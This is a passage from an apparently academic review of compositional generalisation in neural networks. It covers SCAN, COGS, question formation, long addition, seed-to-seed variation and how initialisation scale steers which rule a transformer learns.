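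In a harder split, the training commands required at most 22 actions and the test commands required 24 to 48. The best configuration averaged 20.8 per cent accuracy. When the researchers gave it the correct length of each answer, accuracy rose to 60.2 per cent.

In the split that made SCAN well known, networks were trained on every command without "jump", plus "jump" by itself, which made up about a tenth of training presentations. They were tested on the 7,706 longer commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice". The best configuration got 1.2 per cent right, and the LSTM that had done best overall got 0.08 per cent. Stored phrases do not help here, because 20 of the 21 phrases with "jump" never occur in training.

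Networks did much better when Lake and Baroni isolated "turn left" in the same way, with the best configuration reaching 90.3 per cent. This is because LTURN also appears in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands, so the network practises producing it among other actions, whereas JUMP appears only alone in training. Even so, one typical run translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

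Lake and Baroni also compared the encoder's internal states for different commands by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The nearest training command to "run" was "look", with a cosine of 0.73, while the nearest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had learned what "twice" does to verbs whose vectors resemble that of "run", but its vector for "jump" did not resemble theirs. In the CTL++ experiments, separate representations of the same symbol blocked composition in much the same way.

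Adding a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy gradually, to 38.3 per cent with 8 commands, 77.8 with 16 and 88.4 with 32. Lake and Baroni see the gradual rise as evidence that the network does not extract a rule, since a rule would apply to every command at once. That seems right, but 32 examples out of more than 7,000 is a small number, and a learner that stored each command separately would have gained almost nothing from them.

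### New arrangements of familiar words

In the "jump" split, the network has to learn a nearly unknown word as well as combine it with others. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, removed the first difficulty by holding back only combinations of words that were each common in training. They used the LSTM that had done best overall.

| Held back from training | Accuracy on the held-back commands |
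|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 98.4% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | 47.6% |
| any verb + "right" | 23.5% |
| any verb + "around right" | 2.5% |

In the first row, training still included "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right", and the network transferred the pattern to "jump" almost perfectly. In the last row, training included "jump around left" and "walk right" but no verb with "around right", and the network could not work out the meaning from the parts. The third row is perhaps the most surprising, because the network failed on phrases simpler than those it had learned, such as "walk right" after learning "walk around right".

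These scores suggest that the network learned a more flexible shortcut than a list of 102 phrases. It seems to store templates such as "[verb] around right" whole, without building them from "around" and "right", and to fill the slot with any word it already treats as a verb. The "jump" failure is consistent with this, since the network never saw "jump" in a slot and so had little basis for treating it as a verb.

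After training that included "look around right", the network was almost perfect on "jump around right", so one verb was enough to establish a template. It needed many examples of that verb, though. Accuracy reached about 70 per cent with 64 commands and peaked with 512. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) argues for variety in the training data for transformers. Each of its experiments used only one set of training settings, and there were very large differences between seeds.

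### How much was due to the settings

Lake and Baroni tested many network sizes, but researchers often released later benchmarks with results from a transformer whose settings they had copied from machine translation. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, changed those settings and found that many of the published failures shrank or disappeared.

Their clearest case is COGS, a task of translating English sentences into logical formulas, with a test set of new combinations. The original experiment used early stopping, which ends training once the score on a validation set stops improving. The validation sentences resembled the training sentences, so every reasonable network soon scored close to 100 per cent on them, and the rule halted training while accuracy on new combinations was still rising. With early stopping, the published score was 35 per cent. Simply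 switching it off in the original code gave 65. Csordás and colleagues reached 81 by also using a fixed learning rate, dropping a technique called label smoothing, and rescaling the vectors that represent words and positions. (The network adds these vectors together, so their relative size matters.)

Transformers had trouble with longer answers mainly because of how they encode position. A network that numbers positions from the start of a sequence can learn that answers always end by position 22. Relative encoding instead gives the network the distance between two symbols. Csordás and colleagues combined relative encoding with sharing weights between layers, as in the Neural Data Router.

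| Test | Earlier result | Best result after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, new combinations | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG (operations on lists), longer sequences | 50% | 85% |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72% | 96% |
| SCAN, training answers up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| SCAN, training answers up to 22 actions | 0% | 20% |
| CFQ (questions to database queries), new combinations | 19% | 20% |

On PCFG, training for about ten times as many epochs accounted for 15 points of each gain. Results on CFQ barely changed, so the settings do not explain everything.

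The 22-action limit on training commands explains why the two SCAN rows seem to contradict each other. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so no verb occurs with "around left thrice" or "around right thrice" in training. Counting from the grammar, 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands contain such a phrase, which agrees with the 80 per cent that Csordás and colleagues give for commands with unseen combinations. Their score of 20 per cent is what a network would get if it handled every other command and none of these. The length test is therefore mostly a test of held-out combinations, and better position encoding appears to have solved only the part that concerned length.

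Csordás and colleagues did not run the "jump" split. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, later trained an ordinary transformer on it for 200 epochs without early stopping. It made no errors on the random split but got 99.27 per cent of the "jump" commands wrong. No weight-decay schedule tried in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) got a two-layer transformer to solve the "jump" split either. On COGS, Lake and Baroni's ordinary transformer was wrong on only 6.08 per cent of the items that test new uses of words. The original COGS result was therefore largely due to the experimental choices, but transformers still failed the "jump" split under better ones.

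Regularisation can still matter on the easier split. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), transformers trained on 2,048 SCAN commands took 2,500 to 4,000 steps to generalise in three runs with strong weight decay, and never generalised in three runs without it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses the same number of commands, drawn from the random split. This late generalisation may therefore require only joining familiar phrases, which Lake and Baroni's LSTM learned to do from 840 commands with dropout.

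### Measuring a preference between two answers

Near-zero accuracy shows that a network did not find the compositional solution, but not whether it was biased towards a memorising one. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) built tasks whose training data fit two rules equally well and measured which rule each network was biased towards.

The composition-or-memorisation task has 40 input symbols, each with its own output symbol, and the word "thrice". The network trains on all 40 symbols alone and on "thrice" combined with 6, 24 or 36 of them. When "thrice" is combined with one of the remaining symbols, the compositional rule gives three copies of that symbol's output, while the memorising rule gives one copy regardless of "thrice".

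They first counted the seeds that followed one rule without any mistake. This is easy to interpret but wasteful, because most seeds in this task followed neither rule perfectly. Their more sensitive measure is description length, which treats the network as a device for compressing the held-back answers. Choose a rule and write down the answers it gives. Train the network on the original data and look up the probability it assigns to the first of these answers. Then add that item to the training set, retrain from the same initial weights, and look up the next one. The total cost is

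L = −Σₜ log pₜ₋₁(yₜ | xₜ)

where yₜ is the rule's answer to input xₜ, and pₜ₋₁ is the probability from the network trained on everything before it. An answer with probability 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A rule is cheap if the network already expects its answers or picks them up after a few examples. The network prefers the rule with the lower total.

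The results below are for networks that saw 36 symbols with "thrice" in training, which leaves four for testing. The embedding size is the number of values the network uses to represent each symbol.

| Network | Embedding 16: composition | Embedding 16: memorisation | Embedding 256: composition | Embedding 256: memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1.4 | 49.9 | 0.2 | 139.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 62.3 | 70.9 | 0.9 | 49.4 |
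| LSTM without attention | 42.7 | 38.6 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| Transformer | 147.8 | 6.4 | 70.8 | 107.5 |

With small embeddings, the convolutional network strongly preferred composition and the transformer strongly preferred memorisation, although both had the same training data and optimiser. This suggests that gradient descent has no general preference for either solution. The preferences also depended on embedding size, not just architecture. Larger embeddings reversed the transformer's preference, and LSTMs went from never composing perfectly to doing so in at least 85 per cent of runs. Kharitonov and Chaabouni describe the biases as robust because only 3 of the 136 settings they tested reversed a preference, but that count understates the effect of embedding size on composition.

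The results also depended on the number of examples. When only six symbols had appeared with "thrice", every architecture was biased towards memorisation, including the convolutional one. The same architecture may also compose in one task and memorise in another. Trained on a single example that maps forty copies of one symbol to forty copies of another, nearly all LSTMs learned to count, while the convolutional networks and transformers almost always produced forty copies whatever the input length.

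Kharitonov and Chaabouni also replaced Adam with plain SGD, but most networks then failed to fit the training examples. The few that succeeded showed the same preferences, but they were all transformers and convolutional networks trained on the arithmetic tasks, so these results don't establish whether the optimiser affects composition.

On the "jump" split, convolutional networks translated between 14 and 36 per cent of the test commands correctly, and the other architectures almost none. (*Compositionality decomposed* notes that convolutional networks also did better on SCAN in an earlier study, but made unsystematic errors.) Yet for every architecture, composition had a lower description length than a rule that translates every command containing "jump" as a single JUMP. For the transformer, the description lengths were 7,300 and 23,700 nats. Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that the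 failure on SCAN does not come from a preference for memorisation.

That conclusion depends heavily on the alternative rule, which is easy to beat because a network that has learned to translate "run twice" is unlikely to answer "jump twice" with one action. The network also received the answers in blocks of 1,024. After the first block it had trained on many longer "jump" commands, and in Lake and Baroni's experiment 32 of these were enough for 88 per cent accuracy. Much of the low description length may therefore reflect fast learning from new examples.

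*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) argues instead that the networks have memorised real regularities in the training set. One is that JUMP never appears in the same output as another action, which is true of every training example but not of SCAN as a whole. As a remedy, the paper proposes an architecture that processes syntax and semantics separately, and this improves accuracy substantially over other recurrent networks.

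### Changing the task so that composition pays

In ordinary SCAN training, "jump" means JUMP in every example, so a network can store that fact in its weights without penalty. Lake and Baroni's 2023 method, meta-learning for compositionality, removes the advantage of storing it by changing what the words mean from one training episode to the next. Each episode has its own small invented language. The network receives up to 14 study examples from that language together with a new instruction, the query, and has to produce the answer.

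In the test language, for example, "dax" stands for a red circle and "lug" for a blue one. "Fep" repeats what comes before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. A network that stored "dax = red" in its weights would be wrong in most other episodes. To keep the error low across episodes, a network has to work out each word's meaning from the study examples and then combine the meanings as the query specifies.

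The rest of the training is ordinary. The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, and Adam reduces its error on the answers over 50 passes through 100,000 episodes. The researchers then freeze the weights, so the network can learn about a new language only by processing the examples in its input. They also trained a version on queries that always repeated a study example, so that copying was enough. This version predicted people's answers far less well, which is evidence that the episode format does not produce composition unless the episodes require it.

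Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who studied 14 instructions and then answered 10 queries. The participants gave the compositional answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent when that answer was longer than any they had studied. The most systematic of ten trained networks got every query right when it always gave its most probable answer. When the researchers instead sampled answers from the network's probabilities, it scored 82.4 per cent, and 77.8 per cent on the longer answers.

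The close match between 82.4 and 80.7 is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer in about a fifth of the training queries and chose that proportion to match people's accuracy. Half of the replacements were word-by-word translations, and the rest were noisy applications of the rules. The perfect score is stronger evidence, though it comes from the best of ten runs. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 study examples scored zero in all ten runs, even though the researchers chose when to stop training by looking at the test error.

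For SCAN, they created episodes by randomly shuffling which actions the verbs and directions referred to, while words such as "twice" and "around" kept their meaning. The error rate fell to 0.22 per cent on the "jump" split. Compared with the same transformer under ordinary training, it fell from 51 to 0.04 per cent on the "around right" split and from 100 to 0.06 per cent on the "opposite right" split.

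The shuffling also changes what the test measures. The training command "run twice" can become "jump twice" with the answer LOOK LOOK, so the network is trained on "jump" in every position, with changing meanings and occasionally, by chance, its real one. It also learns from the shuffling that all the verbs are interchangeable, which it would have to discover for itself in ordinary training. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the shuffling uses minimal structural knowledge. The result shows that gradient descent finds a compositional solution when the data favour one, but not which kind of solution it finds when the data are neutral.

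### Objections to the 2023 result

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain why people who understand one combination also understand related ones. Lake and Baroni claimed to have answered this challenge. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) replies that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that some network could compose. To count against their argument, a training method would have to produce such networks reliably, and the paper reports several examples in which the meta-trained model still fails to compose. *Explainability Through Systematicity* adds that the challenge went beyond predicting performance, because Fodor also argued that systematic thought is evidence of an underlying language-like structure.

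*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) raises a more technical objection, that Lake and Baroni's method is better described as "pretraining" than as meta-learning. Meta-learning usually has two levels, learning individual tasks and improving how that learning works. According to the paper, their method has only one, since each episode is a single input to a single large task. This distinction does not affect the error rates, but it does affect how far the ability should extend, because a pretrained network can be expected to handle what resembles its pretraining.

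Lake and Baroni's results fit that expectation. On SCAN's length split, the method got every test command wrong. It also failed completely on the three types of COGS item that need new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query is new, and that meta-learning alone will not make a standard network generalise further. The invented language was a partial exception, since the network handled longer answers there after training on episodes with a wider variety of rules.

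*Compositional-ARC* (2025) later extended the approach to abstract spatial reasoning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also reports that networks trained on a range of related tasks reproduce human patterns of composition by using examples in their input, in a setting where learning stored in the weights fails. It finds the same ability in large language models, though nobody trained them on episodes of this kind. It considers the explanation that ordinary text contains enough passages that introduce something new and then combine it with something familiar, so that predicting the next word rewards composition in a similar way.

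## Question formation and long addition: a different rule in each run

Lake and Baroni trained each SCAN configuration about five times, which is enough for a rough average but too few to show much about how individual runs vary. Researchers have repeated training dozens or hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, on two other tasks: turning English statements into questions and adding long numbers. The runs fit their training data about equally well, but on new kinds of sentences or sums, some get nearly everything right and others get nearly everything wrong.

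### Two rules for making a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", to the front. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained recurrent networks on questions that fit two rules for choosing the auxiliary. One rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The other, which is correct for English, moves the main clause's auxiliary.

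| | Training sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The dog does chase the cats that don't sleep. | The dog that doesn't sleep does chase the cats. |
| Move the main auxiliary | Does the dog chase the cats that don't sleep? | Does the dog that doesn't sleep chase the cats? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Does the dog chase the cats that don't sleep? | Doesn't the dog that sleep does chase the cats? |

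Sentences like the one on the right appeared in training only with an instruction to copy them unchanged. The networks were therefore trained on this sentence structure and on forming questions, but never on forming questions from sentences with this structure.

The experiment compares a shallow rule, which needs only word order, with a structural one, which needs the sentence divided into clauses. This is close to the contrast between memorising and composing, but a network that moves the first auxiliary has not stored any sentences, and its rule works on every new sentence of the kinds it was trained to turn into questions. The experiment therefore measures a bias towards composition only by analogy.

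McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question because most of the networks made small mistakes elsewhere in the sentence. They tried three kinds of recurrent unit: a simple one, the LSTM, and the GRU, a relative of the LSTM with different gates. Some networks had no attention. Others had attention based either on position in the input alone ("location-based") or on comparing the content at each position ("content-based"). The table gives the median share of test questions that began with the main auxiliary, over 100 runs of each design.

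| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed the ordinary test | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The architecture affects which rule a network learns, in ways that are hard to predict from English grammar. Content-based attention pushed the simple networks towards the structural rule and the GRUs away from it. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs to the range of their internal values. A GRU keeps these between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory has no such limit, which makes it easier to count words and so to track their order. When they put the same limit on the LSTM with location-based attention, its median rose from 0.05 to 0.43. Removing the limit from the matching GRU lowered its median from 0.78 to 0.54. Only networks that received the correct sentence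 structure and used it to process each sentence preferred the structural rule both in this task and in a second one, changing the tense of verbs.

Runs of the same design also differed widely. Among simple networks with content-based attention, scores ranged from 0.17, for a network that mostly moved the first auxiliary, to 0.90, for one that mostly moved the main auxiliary, although the two had the same architecture and training data. This gap is nearly as large as the one between the best and worst medians in the table, though the extremes of 100 runs will always lie further apart than medians do. McCoy and colleagues left the cause open because their random seed determined both the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

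### Which sentences push towards which rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained the same six-layer transformer architecture on different data sets, with 50 seeds for each. They kept every question ambiguous between the two rules and varied only the sentences that the network had to copy. Some of these were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The dog that doesn't sleep does chase the cats". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end.

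None of the 50 seeds produced the structural rule when the copied sentences were all right-branching, or when there were no copied sentences. When the copied sentences were all centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the rule. Qin and colleagues attribute this to what a network must track to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the verb closely follows its subject, so neighbouring words are enough. In a centre-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of the main subject while it processes another verb, and it can do this more efficiently by analysing the sentence into clauses. The copied sentences never show how to form the disputed question, so they must influence it through some representation that copying and question formation share.

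Adding 1 per cent of right-branching sentences to centre-embedded training data noticeably reduced the chance that a network learned the structural rule. With 99 per cent right-branching sentences, the networks consistently moved the first auxiliary. With only right-branching sentences, accuracy on the test questions was about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, so the networks no longer followed either rule.

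Qin and colleagues attribute this last result to a lack of variety. They tested the idea by varying the number of sentence structures among 50,000 centre-embedded sentences that the networks had to copy. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the networks learned no general rule. Networks given only one structure to copy applied the structural rule to test sentences with the same or nearly the same structure, and guessed on sentences with very different structures. This is the closest the study comes to memorisation, because the networks had tied their rule to particular structures. With at least 50 structures, nearly every run settled on the structural rule. Between about five and 20, the outcome depended on the seed and often on when training stopped.

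Qin and colleagues measured this instability by testing each network every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the change in accuracy from one test to the next. A hypothetical run that scored 0, 60, 20 and 80 per cent would have changed by 60, 40 and 60 points, an average of 53. On the original data, all runs scored zero on the test questions around the time the training loss levelled off, which means they were all moving the first auxiliary. Many then began to move the main auxiliary, and some swung back and forth between the two rules for the rest of training, while their training loss and their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stayed steady. Lowering the learning rate towards the end did not stabilise all of them.

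In the experiments that mixed the two kinds of copied sentence, every stable run ended at either 0 or 100 per cent. Qin and colleagues found these two clear groups only when they left out the unstable runs. It makes little sense to ask which rule an unstable run learned, because the answer depends on when training stops.

### Sums longer than any in training

Long addition is closer to composition in the sense used here. Adding by hand repeats one step, which turns two digits and a carry into a new digit and a new carry. A network that has learned this step and can repeat it should add 40-digit numbers as well as 35-digit ones.

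Transformers usually have difficulty adding numbers longer than those they were trained on, partly because they fail to match digits with the same place value. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, used two format changes that help. Index hints label each digit with its place, so 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. The second change is to write the numbers backwards. In the usual order, the first digit of an answer can depend on all the later digits, as in 9,999 + 1. Writing the units first lets the network produce each digit as soon as it has the carry.

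With these formats and a suitable encoding of positions, the best of their ten runs, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right. The ten runs used the same training examples in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and answered new sums of up to 40 digits perfectly, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Even the poor runs cannot have stored their answers, since there are about 10⁸⁰ pairs of 40-digit numbers and the training set had 30 million examples. They must have learned a procedure for adding that becomes unreliable on sums longer than those in training.

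In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained transformers on sums of up to 35 digits, in the same backwards format with hints, and tested them on 40-digit sums. For each size of network, they used 200 random seeds. One series of networks had six layers and one to 12 attention heads per layer (a head is a part of the layer that looks up information at other positions). The other had eight heads per layer and one to 12 layers.

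At many of these sizes, a typical run handled the longer sums either well or hardly at all. The scores formed two clusters, so an average over all 200 runs would represent few of them.

Such clusters can be an artefact of strict scoring, because a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose a network gets each of 40 digits right with the same probability, independently of the others. It would get 1.5 per cent of whole sums right at 90 per cent accuracy per digit, 67 per cent at 99 per cent, and 96 per cent at 99.9 per cent. Runs spread evenly over a narrow range of digit accuracy could therefore cluster near 0 and 100 per cent accuracy on whole sums. This is a realistic concern here because Zhou and colleagues found that, apart from two runs that failed almost completely, over 90 per cent of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit.

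Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a measure without a pass mark. For each test sum they took the character of the correct answer to which the network gave the lowest probability p, and averaged its loss over all sums:

error = average over sums of the largest −log p

A sum whose worst character has probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The researchers used the worst character because wrong digits are rare, so an average over all the digits would hide them. The two clusters remained at the sizes where they had appeared with accuracy, even when the researchers used the lowest probability instead of its logarithm. For addition, the evidence is the visible shape of these distributions. In a simpler task, counting upwards from one number to another, the failed runs were more spread out on the continuous measure than on accuracy,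 so part of the sharpness there came from the scoring.

### Why an average can rise smoothly while single runs jump

When there are two kinds of run, the average score depends on how common each kind is:

average = q × (score of a successful run) + (1 − q) × (score of a failed run)

where q is the share of runs that succeed. In the following invented example, a successful run always scores 90 per cent and a failed one 5 per cent, whatever the size of the network. Only q changes.

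| Network size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily with network size, although no network scores close to 56 per cent. The most common score jumps from 5 to 90 per cent between sizes 2 and 3, but nothing special happens there. A researcher who trained one network of each size would see a single jump in 63 per cent of cases, though not always at the same size. In another 30 per cent of cases, some larger network would do worse than a smaller one.

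This matters for a long dispute over why some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. One camp holds that the abilities require that size, and another that the jumps come from how the models are scored. Zhao and colleagues argue that many jumps are real for the individual network but reflect a gradual change in the odds that a network learns the ability. In their addition experiments, the most common score rose abruptly at a certain size, while the average score, the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy, and the average score among those runs rose more smoothly. Larger networks thus succeeded more often and also did better when they succeeded.

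The one real threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The smallest networks failed on the longer sums with every seed, and successful runs appeared abruptly once a network had two heads per layer or, in the other series, three layers. Networks below the threshold probably cannot represent the solution, or training cannot reach it. Once a network is above the threshold, whether a run finds the solution depends on the seed. A researcher who trained a single network in this range could easily conclude that it was too small. If 30 per cent of runs succeed, there is still a 17 per cent chance that five runs all fail.

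Widening a network can make it less likely to find the general rule. In the counting task, the networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to continue to 60. As Zhao and colleagues widened a four-layer network, its average accuracy over 250 seeds first fell and then rose. Accuracy among the successful runs, defined here as those above 50 per cent, rose throughout, so the average first fell because fewer runs succeeded.

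### From toy grammars to a pretrained language model

Zhao and colleagues repeated the question-formation experiment with 80 seeds per setting and trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues. When 10 per cent of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the runs split into one group at 0 per cent and another between 80 and 100 per cent. Even when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, some runs still moved the first auxiliary. Zhao and colleagues found these clusters without removing unstable runs, perhaps because longer training gave more runs time to settle.

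They also compared network sizes on a mixture with 90 per cent centre-embedded sentences. Three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent and seldom reached 100. Most six-layer networks reached 100 per cent, but some scored 0. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but in some runs it was the wrong rule, so the capacity to follow a rule is evidently separate from the preference for a particular rule.

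Similar clusters appear in a task without any English. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 270 small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets from examples that fit either of two rules. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other accepts it if the brackets nest properly. The training set contained no strings like "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule. Most networks ended up close to one rule or the other. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting.

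A small third group of these networks accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have wrongly accepted half of the unacceptable ones. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All of these networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay.

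On other tasks, scores form a continuous spread with a long tail instead of clusters. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, 278 networks first learned distances and other relations between cities, then trained on a new task about angles, using only cities from the same part of the world. On angles that mixed the Americas with the rest of the world, 216 networks scored no better than networks that had no way of relating the two regions. Another 47 did slightly better, 12 scored between 30 and 40 per cent, and three scored above 40.

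Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training all the weights. The training text combined news articles with questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most of the 80 runs of the smaller model scored near zero. With 10 per cent, the runs formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 reached roughly that level. The clusters also appeared in the loss, and were unlikely to be due to chance according to Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak (p < 0.001). The training loss over the same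 number of seeds had a single smooth peak, so the ordinary training signal again did not reveal the split.

The result supports the general point about seeds but adds little on composition. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the main difference between the clusters is whether the model produces a valid answer. The larger model reached at least the guessing level in every run with 10 per cent MMLU questions, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its size. But it also made five passes through its training data and the smaller one only two, so size may not be the whole reason. Partial re-initialisation is also a limited substitute for full retraining, because every run inherits the same lower layers and, with them, most of what the original training determined. These experiments can't show how much two full training runs of a large model would differ, and the other networks in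 this section are very small by current standards.

### Initial weights or the order of examples?

Most of these experiments cannot show whether the initial weights or the order of examples caused the differences between runs, because McCoy and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues (in their addition runs) changed both together. Zhou and colleagues changed the initial weights but kept the order of examples fixed in their ten addition runs, so different initial weights were enough to produce very different results.

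The order can matter as well. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained image networks to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical. They started from networks that had already learned to match pictures with captions, and trained some of them only on pairs of squiggles. The best design then reached median accuracies of 97 to 99 per cent over five runs on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, but one of the five runs did much worse on all three. In another design, trained on handwritten characters, two of five runs fell well behind the rest.

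All runs of a design started from the same pretrained weights, so Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the runs differed only in how examples were grouped into batches. They also conclude that this grouping decides whether a network finds the general solution, which would confirm what Liška and colleagues suspected in 2018, when they re-ran two sets of starting weights. But Tartaglini and colleagues had added a new output layer to each network, and such a layer normally starts with random weights. Unless they gave it the same weights in every run, the grouping was not the only difference. Five runs are also too few to tell a second cluster from one or two unlucky results.

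The networks that had learned about cities provide a cleaner test, because learning the angle task required no new layer. The researchers chose seven of them and trained each on the angle task 14 times, with the examples in a different order each time. For a good network, the order hardly mattered, and all 14 scores lay between 31.5 and 35.5 per cent. A poor network scored between 5 and 10 per cent whatever the order. One network in the middle scored anywhere from 9 to 31 per cent. The seven networks were not chosen at random. But in a random sample of 43 networks, the seed of the original training accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in scores, and the order of the angle examples accounted for only part of the rest.

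Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they combined three sets of initial weights with five orders of examples. The order changed the results considerably even when the initial weights were the same, but some initial weights, which they compare to winning lottery tickets, did well with almost any order. Three sets are too few to show how common such weights are. In the city networks, by contrast, successful initial weights did not keep their advantage when the order changed.

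Both the initial weights and the order of the training examples can change the outcome, so there is probably no general answer to which is responsible. How much the order matters depends on the initial weights, and the results from the city networks suggest that it matters most when those weights don't already determine the outcome. A network that has already learned suitable representations reaches the general solution with nearly any order, whereas the order may matter more for a network that starts from random weights.

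## Anchor functions: how initial weights and weight decay steer a transformer

Liška and colleagues compared different random draws of the initial weights, all of the same typical size, and found little effect on whether a network composes. Changing the typical size can make a large difference. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* reports that, on a task that two rules fit, small transformers with smaller initial weights learned a different rule from those with larger ones. Later work on similar tasks reports that weight decay also matters, and that its timing may matter as much as its strength.

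### Two rules for the same sums

Each input is a row of nine numbers. Two adjacent numbers are anchors, each from 1 to 4, and each anchor stands for an operation: 1 adds 5, 2 adds 1, 3 subtracts 2 and 4 subtracts 8. The other seven numbers lie between 20 and 99. The network has to apply both operations to the key, which is the number just before the anchors, and ignore the other six. In the row 23, 1, 2, 43, 46, 74, 54, 44, 72, the key is 23 and the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

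Four anchors make 16 ordered pairs, and 14 of these have correct answers in training. The pair (3, 4) should subtract 10, but the researchers deliberately trained the networks to subtract 6. They left the pair (4, 3) out of training, then tested which answer the networks gave for it. The table shows the arithmetic for a key of 50.

| Pair | Answer in training | Answer by composing | Answer by copying the mirrored pair |
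|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| (2, 1) | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| (3, 4) | 44 (mislabelled) | 40, unless stored as an exception | 44 |
| (4, 3) | never shown | 40 | 44 |

Addition gives the same result in either order, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) always have the same answer, as do the four other combinations that occur in training in both orders. A network can therefore fit the data either by learning what each anchor does or by learning one formula for each combination of anchors, regardless of order. The second is a memorising solution because it stores whole combinations. The mislabelled pair, (3, 4), slightly favours memorising, because a composing network has to store that pair as an exception, while a memorising network needs no exceptions.

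### Smaller initial weights

The researchers drew each initial weight from a normal distribution around zero with

standard deviation = 1 / d^γ

where d is the number of inputs to the layer. They call γ the initialisation rate, and a higher rate means smaller weights. In a layer with 400 inputs, the common default of 0.5 gives a typical size of 0.05, and a rate of 0.8 gives about 0.008.

They varied the rate and the depth, from two to six layers with one attention head each, and trained on 900,000 rows. On the missing pair, networks with small initial weights composed, while those with larger ones copied the mirrored pair, in some settings almost without error. Deep networks with the largest initial weights had apparently stored individual rows, because they scored below 90 per cent even on familiar pairs when the only change was to put keys in positions where those numbers had never appeared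 in training.

All these runs also used weight decay. At the chosen strength and learning rates, weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight by only about a tenth over the whole run, so the initial scale is the more likely cause of the change.

These results show which solutions training can reach from a given scale, but they give less information about the probability P(f | S) of reaching each one. For each setting, the researchers tried nine learning rates, kept the highest accuracy for each rule separately, and averaged these maxima over three seeds, so a setting could in principle score well on both rules. They also trained the GPT-2 architecture, the design of an early OpenAI language model, four times at each rate. It showed the same switch over a narrower range of rates.

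Composition is still possible at the default initialisation scale. In a three-layer network with an initialisation rate of 0.5, and with both (3, 4) and (4, 3) held out, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay raised the average accuracy on (4, 3) over nine runs.

### What happens inside the two kinds of network

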